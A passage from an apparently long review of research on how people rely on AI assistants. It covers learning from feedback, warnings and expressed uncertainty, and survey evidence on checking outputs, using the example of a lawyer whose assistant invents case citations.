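Low stakes may bias the results in the other direction. Participants lose at most a few cents by accepting a wrong answer, so they have little reason to check it. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they could not look answers up, which is a lawyer's main defense against errors. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up. We can therefore infer little from either study's acceptance rates about a lawyer who can open a law report and could lose her client's case.

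Most participants are also new to the tool and often to the task. They were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about half of the papers acknowledged this as a limitation. Mishra and colleagues deliberately excluded professional car dealers. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year may have learned which answers to doubt, or may have stopped checking, but neither habit can show up in a 17-minute session with an unfamiliar system.

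Yes-or-no answers are also a poor model of what chatbots produce. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a user who agrees with an assistant's argument but does not follow its recommendation. It is unclear whether she relied on the assistant. For a legal brief, researchers could score each citation and claim separately and count how many planted errors remain in the final version.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants worked on three realistic tasks with a chatbot and a search engine on the same screen. The researchers inserted plausible false statements into the chatbot's replies, measured how far these influenced the finished work, and logged what participants did along the way. Such logs can show whether someone who avoided an error looked up the claim or never read that part of the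 reply.

A developer could go further and plant rare errors in the work of experienced users, with their consent. A missed error might reach a client, so the developer would have to reveal every planted error before the user sends the work out. Users who know about the test may check more than usual, at least at first, so the test would have to run long enough for them to return to their ordinary habits.

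## Whether users learn from experience where the assistant fails

Someone who uses an assistant every day might learn which of its answers to doubt. A lawyer, for example, could discover over a few months that hers is reliable on famous decisions but tends to invent obscure ones. She can learn this only if she finds out which cases it invented. Researchers use the term "ground-truth feedback" for seeing the correct answer after making a decision. Shaw and Nave tested such feedback only together with payment.

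### Five conversations with the same assistant

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied only the feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI system, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The instructions warned them that the AI system might be wrong.

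The researchers told the system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, the system always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Participant's own answer to the last question | Feedback | System always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong |
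|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Confident and right (experiment 3) | no | 38% | – | 48% |

When people got feedback, they followed the system that had been right far more than the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the system's record made no significant difference to how much people followed it, even after four wrong answers in a row. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports no learning on average in an experiment without feedback. People in that experiment judged from an image whether someone was over 21 and then saw an AI recommendation.

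In experiment 3 the system's last answer was wrong in every group, so all four rates in the bottom two rows measure overreliance. When the system had been right until then, feedback raised acceptance of its one wrong answer from 38% to 67%. Participants had learned how often the system was right, but this didn't help them spot the exception. Trusting an adviser after four right answers is sensible and usually works, but to catch a good assistant's rare errors, users need to know where they occur as well as how often.

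Explanations may help people learn from feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments on how well people and AI systems do together. Among studies where the system explained its answers, those that gave people feedback had joint results 0.6 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, there was no clear sign that feedback helped. One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to connect with the error, such as a misread date. But other differences between the studies could also account for the result. The paper also cites a survey of 124 studies of decisions made with AI systems, only six of which gave people feedback on outcomes, so most of what researchers know about reliance comes from people who had little chance to learn.

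### Knowing the subject already

People were much harder to persuade in experiment 3 because Jones and colleagues changed the last question. In the first two experiments, they used the question each participant was least sure of, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In experiment 3, they used one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence.

People who are unsure may change their answers regardless of what the system says. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants in experiment 1 would have switched by chance, compared with 3% in experiment 3. Even after watching the system fail four times, unsure participants followed it at well above the chance rate. Only participants who were confident and had received feedback followed a consistently wrong system at a rate not significantly above chance.

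Knowledge can partly replace feedback, because people who know a subject can recognize a bad argument. In the pooled data, true and false answers were about equally persuasive to people who were 50% confident, but true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive to people who were 90% confident. This advantage appeared only in conversation, not with one-line hints. But confidence is a poor safeguard, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask assistants about things they don't know.

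Rejecting wrong answers did not teach people to distrust the assistant. In the early conversations of experiment 3, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the assistant, they followed its true answers 81% of the time and its false ones 48%, so they evidently noticed some difference. Yet by the last conversation, those who had talked to the always-wrong system trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

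These results come from single sessions, mostly with students who earned nothing for being right and were not allowed to look anything up. The system's answers were also meant to mislead them. An assistant whose mistakes are unintended may argue for them less skillfully, and a user who encounters hundreds of such mistakes over a year has more chances to notice them.

### Human advisers and the starting level of trust

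In a fourth experiment, the AI system was now GPT-5, and some participants got advice from another participant instead. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the AI system's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser and the participant agreed from the start.

A good record helped only the AI system. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to its answer if it had always been right, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often didn't know the subject. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. People may have learned from the feedback that an adviser was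 right, but suspected from the explanation that the adviser had been lucky. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would weigh an assistant's advice against that of a doctor or an experienced colleague.

People had high trust in the AI system before it had any track record. When their first conversation with it began with a disagreement, 83% switched to its answer. The share was 90% after the system had given four right answers, which was not a significant increase, and 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors. They also found some sign that the share rose after right answers, from 74% to 90%, in an exploratory comparison that adjusted for how often the system was arguing for the truth.

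Trust can also grow where no answer is clearly right or wrong. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed people writing with a chatbot and found that their trust in it rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their belief in their own ability fell by about as much. At that rate, each would shift by about one point over ten turns.

### Patterns that people expect and patterns they can see

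To learn where an assistant fails, people need to see a pattern in its errors. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues gave participants nearly ideal conditions for this. Participants learned the result of each attempt and then saw a summary. The tasks ran from easiest to hardest or the reverse, and all the failures were at one end. Yet the average bid to use the tool fell only from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five.

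The bids are a good measure of reliance because participants had a reason to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and could use the tool. Otherwise, she could not use it. Bidding less than the tool was worth to her could only make her miss a good deal, and bidding more could only make her overpay.

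Average bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy and hard diagrams (23 and 25 cents), but Anthis and colleagues had designed the study to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. In a survey, participants did lower their expectations of AI tools more after failures on easy diagrams. An exploratory analysis found an exception in the bids among people who rarely follow news or stories about AI. After seeing five failures on easy diagrams, they bid nine cents less than people who follow such material daily or weekly.

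Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. A pattern is aligned if it matches what the user expected, as when a tool fails on the hardest tasks. It is clear if the user can tell with some certainty what the tool can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because people need fewer examples to learn a pattern they already partly expect. But a strange pattern can also be clear. If the lawyer's assistant invented every case it cited from before 1950 and none after, she would find this odd but could quickly learn to work around it. She couldn't learn which cases to check if it invented one in 15 with no visible pattern.

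People in the experiment hardly minded whether the failure pattern was aligned, perhaps because both patterns were clear. Everyday assistants seldom fail so predictably. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident error on a similar-looking one, and who can't tell in advance where the weak spots are. Such an assistant can be hard to use well even if its average performance is excellent. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up with hidden patterns, such as a tool that fails whenever a label contains an unusual character. They expect hidden patterns to put people off more than failures on easy tasks do.

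### From one error to other tasks

People who can't see the pattern in an assistant's errors have to guess it from the errors they encounter. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people guess as if the assistant were a person. They gave people and ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants who had to predict its results still expected it to fail on the problems that people fail. They also lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

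Even with feedback, some users keep relying on an AI system for tasks that people do better. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and after each they saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI system was right 66% of the time on both hard and easy problems, while people were right 23% of the time on hard problems and 78% on easy ones, so the best policy was to use the AI system only for hard problems. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, apparently because its success on hard problems convinced them that it must be better at easy ones too. When the researchers described the system as a "black box" and removed its name and other humanlike features, 15% chose it for both kinds, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

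The groups had fewer than 60 people each, and Dreyfuss and Raux picked success rates that made this mistake especially likely. Still, participants got much more feedback than most chatbot users do. They also saw results only for the option they chose, as people do at work. Someone who hands every task to the assistant stops finding out how well she would have done without it.

Strange errors can drive people away from a good assistant. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly useful. Some of the errors were understandable, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were equally useless but stranger, like recommending baby food. After seeing the understandable errors, 49% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39%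 after seeing the strange ones.

This seems to conflict with the diagram experiment, where failures on easy tasks hardly mattered. The most likely explanation is that the parents saw a few odd errors with no clear pattern, so they judged them by what such errors would mean in a person, which is a poor guide for assistants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research by Vafa and colleagues in which participants could use a person's performance on one task to predict that person's performance on another, but predicted poorly when they did the same for a language model.

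Users' beliefs about an assistant's accuracy also carry over between tasks that have little in common. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Each task had ten questions. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right. Participants whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates about 3 points higher.

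Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between tasks as irrational, which is too strict. An assistant's success at one task is some evidence of how well it will do at others, though in this experiment the researchers had set its accuracy on each task independently. Part of the link between people's estimates for one task and the next may also come from people who rate everything highly. But when the analysis left out people's beliefs about the previous task, the assistant's actual accuracy on that task also predicted their starting estimates for the next one. Since the order of tasks was random, this is better evidence that experience itself carried over.

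Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user initially believes that an assistant is right 70% of the time, about as firmly as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. She then sees three right answers and seven wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to 10 out of 20, or 50%. If she moves half as far, she ends at 60%. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because Biswas and colleagues inferred the firmness of each belief from participants' answers to hypothetical questions, and noise in those answers would make people look slower to learn than they are.

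### Two weeks of ordinary use

Few studies follow people for longer than a session. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight regular chatbot users a browser extension that asked them to rate a conversation right away and again when an email on the same subject arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those 40.

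Eight participants are too few to establish a general trend, and trust was the only one of five ratings that changed significantly in the statistical sense. Answering the surveys twice may also have made participants more critical, and one said the surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her. The interviews are more useful because they describe how participants discovered errors. People who ran chatbot-written code saw at once whether it worked. An estate agent was certain about a workplace policy when she emailed colleagues about it, and she learned of its repeal only because one of them objected. Throughout the two weeks, participants kept agreeing with the chatbots and acting on their advice.

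### Finding out whether users see their errors

A developer who expects users to compensate for a flaw should first find out whether those users ever see the errors it causes. This varies greatly by task, even with the same assistant.

| Task | What can reveal an error | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a test for the fault | the test fails | seconds or minutes |
| Citation in a brief | looking it up, or the opposing lawyer | minutes, or weeks |
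| Workplace policy | a colleague objects | days, if ever |
| Health advice that nobody verifies | symptoms, or a later visit to a doctor | months, if ever |

People who work with coding agents have a better chance than most users of learning which output to doubt, because failing tests often show them promptly that a particular piece of code is wrong. But they learn only about faults that someone has written a test for, and code with a security hole can pass every test.

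Experience can mislead users about the reliability of health advice they don't verify. Suppose someone asks an assistant about back pain, follows a useless suggestion and feels better three weeks later, as she would have done anyway. She now has a reason to trust the assistant more. As Jones and colleagues note, feedback on things like diet may also come too late to learn from, and many outcomes have several possible causes. If she is a programmer, she may also trust the assistant's health advice because she has seen its code pass tests.

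Asking users how often they run into errors can't establish whether they learn where the assistant fails, because they can report only the errors they found. They may also think they are doing better than they are. In experiments with some 500 people, described in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done.

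A better measure is the share of accepted errors that users later discover. With users' consent, the developer could sample outputs they acted on, have experts mark the wrong ones, and ask the users some weeks later whether anything turned out to be wrong. At an error rate of 7%, the experts would need to review about 1,400 outputs to find 100 errors. The developer should ask each user only once, since the question may prompt her to check. What she blamed for the error also matters, because she learns nothing about the assistant if she attributes the error to her own typing.

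What the lawyer can learn depends largely on what she checks. Suppose her assistant invents 13% of obscure cases and 1% of famous ones, and she looks up 20 of each every month. She will find two or three invented obscure cases a month and one invented famous case about every five months, so she should be able to see the pattern within a few months. If she then checks only obscure cases, she will save time, but she won't notice if a new version starts inventing famous ones. Checking a few famous cases at random would help her notice such a change.

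When users can't see an assistant's errors, they can't respond to a decline in its quality, so the decline does its full harm. But they can start checking less when they hear that a flaw has been fixed, and if they then check too little, they won't learn that from experience.

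## Whether warnings and expressions of doubt change what users do

When users can't find an assistant's errors on their own, a developer can try warning them. Users may ignore the warning, or they may become more suspicious of all the assistant's answers, including the correct ones.

If a warning makes users equally suspicious of every answer, they will mostly reject right ones, because most answers are right. Suppose a warning makes the lawyer reject 10 percentage points more of the cases her assistant gives her, whether they are real or invented. If 7% are invented, out of every 100 cases she rejects 0.7 more invented ones and 9.3 more real ones. She loses less if she looks up the cases she doubts instead of rejecting them, but she still looks up about 13 real cases for each invented one she catches. A useful warning therefore has to lower acceptance of wrong answers much more than acceptance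 of right ones.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 relevant studies. Organization-backed advisors are assistants that people take to be giving information on an organization's behalf, such as an airline's service chatbot. The review distinguishes whether a warning makes users skeptical, whether it leads them to try to verify the answer, and whether it changes how much they rely on it. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether users overlooked it, didn't bother to check, or checked and missed the error. Few of the studies involved a real organization's assistant.

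The review concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. It considers telling users where an assistant tends to fail more promising, though few studies have tested this.

### Standing notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning most familiar to ChatGPT's users. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses if they saw the warning and 15.3% if they didn't.

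The title claims more than the trial can show. The students rejected most of the advice even without a notice, so there was little reliance to reduce. The confidence interval is also wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds that they would switch. The researchers had written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so none of the advice was clearly wrong and the trial could not detect selective reliance.

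Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a better result from a disclaimer. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, and then advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. For a third group, the advice argued for an answer without naming it. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

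| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Selective reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, and it took people little extra time. But this was one significant result among a dozen comparisons, so it could easily be chance. People's final answers were also not significantly more accurate. The improvement did not carry over to a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. People who saw the disclaimer in that task fully adopted fewer of the bad estimates (21% instead of 32%) but also fewer of the good ones (39% instead of 47%), which looks more like general caution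 than better judgment.

A notice that only says assistants make mistakes tells most people nothing new. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% of whom already thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results. This may be why a reminder to verify did better than ChatGPT's notice. However, ChatGPT's notice also tells people to check important information, and a survey of what people like can't show what they will do.

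Any benefit from a warning may also fade with repetition. Bo and colleagues expect users to learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, but their participants saw it only four times in about ten minutes. Tesla drivers, who saw a reminder about every three miles, soon learned to dismiss it without paying more attention to the road.

### Describing where the assistant fails

The lawyer could use a description of an assistant's weak spots to decide which cases to look up. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which such descriptions helped people find errors and rely on AI systems more appropriately in three kinds of task. Mozannar and colleagues later used software to find a model's failure patterns and taught users to recognize them. The training made people more accurate when they classified images with an AI system's help, but not when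 they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed with the language model. For each group of similar problems, they measured the share of the model's errors that fell in the group, which they call coverage, and the ratio of wrong answers to right ones within it. They considered a group worth teaching if this error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one problem in three wrong.

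Such groups exist, but they may cover few of a good model's errors. Among 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require, GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%, so even a user who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of the other errors. A lower threshold would cover more errors, but users would have more patterns to remember and would doubt more right answers. Patterns also differ between models, so the developer would have to find them again for each new version. The automated methods that Stringham and colleagues tried had mixed success at finding patterns the researchers already knew about.

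In a user study, teaching people the patterns helped them predict when the model would fail, but it did not make their answers more accurate. A person may know that the model is bad at a type of problem and still be unable to solve it herself. But the lawyer can look up any case she has learned to doubt, so better predictions would probably mean fewer invented cases in her briefs.

### Doubt in the answer itself

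An assistant can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether this helps people catch errors. They showed 210 people recordings of a game in which a player described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 picked a piece from a set of 24 and placed it on a board the player couldn't see. The participants said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

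Each participant saw one version of the model's messages. In one version, the researchers added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves, which they could do only because they knew which moves were wrong. In another, they added one wherever the model's own estimates showed high uncertainty.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Selective reliance |
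|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message and exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| The same, with doubt on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| The same, with doubt where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

An exact description of the piece lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. Adding doubt targeted at the wrong moves lowered their acceptance by another 21 points. But when the doubt came from the model's own uncertainty, people also rejected many right moves. If anything, they relied on the model less selectively than with the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

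People responded to the model's doubt, but marking moves as doubtful at random would have picked out the wrong ones almost as well. Of the moves the model marked, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves in the study. When it marked a correct move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

In a larger set of moves and with three models, uncertainty predicted errors somewhat better. A rule that expressed doubt whenever uncertainty was above its median would have marked 57 to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41 to 48% of right ones. Suppose the lawyer's assistant did no better with citations and invented 7% of them. Out of every hundred citations, it would mark about four or five of the seven invented ones and around 40 real ones, so only about one in ten marked citations would be invented.

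The models showed especially little sign of error when the set contained pieces similar to the right one. Errors rose from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty barely changed, because the models often chose a similar piece with about as much confidence as they'd had in the right one. An assistant that mixes up two cases with similar names might be as confident as when it has the right case.

The highlighted words in the law school questions had a similar problem. A word's low probability can mean that the model was choosing between two ways of saying the same thing, so it is a poor sign of a factual error. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14. People also took longer to answer and thought the advice was less accurate. Expressed doubt can help people rely on advice selectively, but only if it closely matches where the errors are. Blanchard and colleagues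 cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

### Pauses, counterarguments and trust

A developer can also make users think before they accept an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an assistant's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds worked no better than asking about assumptions alone. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, even though they were less effective.

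Such questions may help users most when they trust the assistant too much, and may hinder them when they trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) varied what the assistant showed according to how much the user trusted it. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and other participants answered school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each one alone before seeing the AI system's answer and stated confidence. After giving a final answer, they saw the correct one and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

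When doctors disagreed with the system, their responses varied strongly with how much they trusted it. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. This is a correlation among a few dozen doctors at most, and the distrustful ones may have been more stubborn. Low trust was not unreasonable, since the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the system was right 71% of the time.

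The researchers then had the system give reasons for its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Each kind of explanation reduced the mistakes it was meant to reduce, both for doctors and for people answering science questions. Another version of the study used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people per group. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65% to 44%, and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. Across these moments of low and high trust, selective reliance rose from about 17 to 32 points.

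Always showing the same explanations worked less well, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons made less accurate diagnoses. A forced ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. But a message that the AI system was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

These gains depend on knowing how much the user trusts the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how well the user and the system had done so far, but the correlation between their estimates and reported trust was about 0.5 at best. Asking after every answer would annoy most users, and outside an experiment, users seldom see the correct answer each time. Arguing harder whenever a user is doubtful is also risky. If she has lost trust because a new version makes more errors, the assistant will be talking her out of a justified suspicion. The researchers suggest acting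 on whether trust matches the assistant's real reliability. This would avoid the problem, but that match is even harder to measure than trust.

### Whether unmarked answers look safe

If an assistant marks some answers as doubtful, users may assume that the rest are safe. Researchers who study labels on false news call this the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) explains that people trust unlabeled items more because they assume these have passed a fact check. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes research in which labels made people believe the marked false stories less but the unmarked false stories more. A participant testing *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights dubious passages on web pages, raised the same worry about text without highlights.

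The puzzle experiment directly tests the implied truth effect with an AI assistant, because Poelitz and colleagues report how often people accepted wrong moves that carried no expression of doubt. Acceptance of these moves rose from 56% to 62% when expressions of doubt on other moves were based on the model's own uncertainty. It fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers placed the doubt only on wrong moves, perhaps because accurate warnings made people examine the other moves more carefully. The rise is small and could be chance, so the implied truth effect is a plausible but unestablished risk for AI assistants.

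If warnings make users more likely to accept unmarked errors, even a small increase can matter when the assistant misses most of its errors. When the model expressed doubt about a wrong move, acceptance fell by about 16 points, from 57% to 41%. If acceptance of unmarked errors rose by 6 points, the model would have to mark more than about 27% of its errors before people accepted fewer wrong answers overall. Developers should therefore measure acceptance of unmarked errors with and without the warnings, and compare the change with the share of errors that the warnings catch.

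In the news research, marking some verified stories as true reduced the implied truth effect. The lawyer's AI assistant could likewise mark each case as found in a legal database, not found, or not yet looked up, so that she wouldn't assume a case without a warning had been checked.

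## How people check and work around errors in everyday use

Most of what researchers know about when and how users check AI answers outside the laboratory comes from surveys, which seem to contradict each other. Two thirds of employees in one survey say they have relied on AI output without evaluating it, while nearly nine in ten users in another say they verify it at least some of the time.

### What the surveys asked

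Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The accounting firm EY surveyed over 15,000 people in 15 regions for its 2025 AI Sentiment Index, according to FM magazine's *AI concerns are more complex than technology replacing people*. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* gives the index's figure on checking AI output. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe put mostly open questions to 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, 187 of whom used chatbots.

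| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | employees | relying on output without evaluating it | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | students who use AI | relying on output without evaluating it | 76% |
| EY, 2025 | general public | reviewing AI-generated texts, images or translations | 31% |
| Ryser and colleagues | chatbot users | always verifying | 38% |
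| Ryser and colleagues | chatbot users | verifying selectively | 51% |
| Ryser and colleagues | chatbot users | never verifying | 11% |

When Gillespie and colleagues break "complacent use" down by age, income and training, they count everyone who answered "rarely" or more often. If the 66% follows the same rule, it includes people who check 99 outputs out of 100, so it does not mean that two thirds of employees routinely skip checking. It also roughly matches the smaller survey, in which 62% of users do not always verify, although the 66% sounds more alarming as reported. The same rule would mean that the remaining third of employees have never used an output without evaluating it, which is harder to believe.

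EY's 31% measures how many people review AI-generated content, which may not involve checking facts. Someone can review an email for tone without checking the date in it. If the percentage is out of everyone EY surveyed, the total also includes people who had no AI-generated content to review. Ryser and colleagues cite the same index as evidence that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content, which is a stronger claim than The Decoder reports.

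EY's next survey, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), covered 18,152 people in 23 markets but gives no figure on checking. Its results suggest that people are giving AI systems more to do. The share who had described symptoms to AI and asked for a diagnosis rose from 19% to 26% in a year, though a change in the countries surveyed may explain part of the rise. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention.

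### Why stated trust and stated checking are poor guides

People use AI systems they say they don't trust. In the Melbourne study, 54% were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% used it regularly. Employees who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically, but their knowledge of AI predicted critical engagement better than their trust did.

Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63%, compared with 46%), but also more likely to say that they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53%, compared with 40%). Both answers can be honest, because a person can check most outputs and still let some errors through. A company that asked only one of these questions would conclude that training makes staff either more careless or less, depending on which one it asked.

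People also differ in which outputs they think need checking. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants said they always verified what a chatbot told them, but accepted its summaries uncritically. They may have thought that a summary of a real document couldn't contain anything made up.

None of these survey responses shows what share of wrong outputs people accept. A better survey would ask about the last AI answer the person acted on, what they did to check it, and how long that took. Researchers could then compare these accounts with chat logs and browser histories, if participants agreed to share them. This would still miss errors that participants never discovered, but it would distinguish people who opened a source from those who reread a paragraph and decided it sounded fine.

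### What prompts a check

Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the answers to their open questions are more useful than their percentages. One participant saw more reason to check when a wrong answer would do more damage, when they knew too little to judge the answer, or when it seemed illogical.

A quarter of participants said they checked answers according to the stakes, verifying material for a university essay but not trivia. This is sensible and limits harm as long as people notice when the stakes change. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) warns that people typically start with simple tasks, such as drafting emails, and move on to weightier decisions without adding oversight. Someone used to accepting recipes without checking them may do the same with a dosage.

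Unfamiliarity with a subject prompts checking less reliably, even though people should check most where they know least. Some said they did, but Ryser and colleagues found that those who didn't verify mostly seemed to lack the relevant expertise. One explained, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". Checking an unfamiliar subject also takes longer and may require access to paid sources.

Waiting for an answer to look odd is the least reliable way to decide when to check, because it misses errors that look plausible. Suppose seven of every hundred cases cited by a lawyer's AI assistant are invented, and three of those look strange, perhaps because they name a court that did not exist at the time. She looks up those three and finds that all of them are fake. Because she doesn't know about the other four, which end up in her brief, it looks to her as if she catches every fake.

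Newer models make it harder to spot a fabricated case by its unfamiliar name, because many of the real cases they cite are unfamiliar too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, with a median of over 500 later citations. The median for one version of GPT-4o was 105.

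Knowing that AI assistants invent facts does not by itself make people use them less. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of participants had heard of the problem and 68% had experienced it, but 49% said it had not changed their trust. Some of the 31% who reported a large loss of trust had lost it during the survey, when they saw an example of an invented answer.

### Asking for sources

One participant in five wanted chatbots to cite their sources consistently. A source helps only if the user opens it and reads the relevant part. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted answers more when they had references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, but lost that trust once they looked the references up. References can therefore increase misplaced trust among users who never check them.

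Commercial legal research tools look up real documents before answering, but *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which they still gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists may conclude that the citation is sound when the court actually decided something else. She also has to read the passage, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

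### Asking a second model

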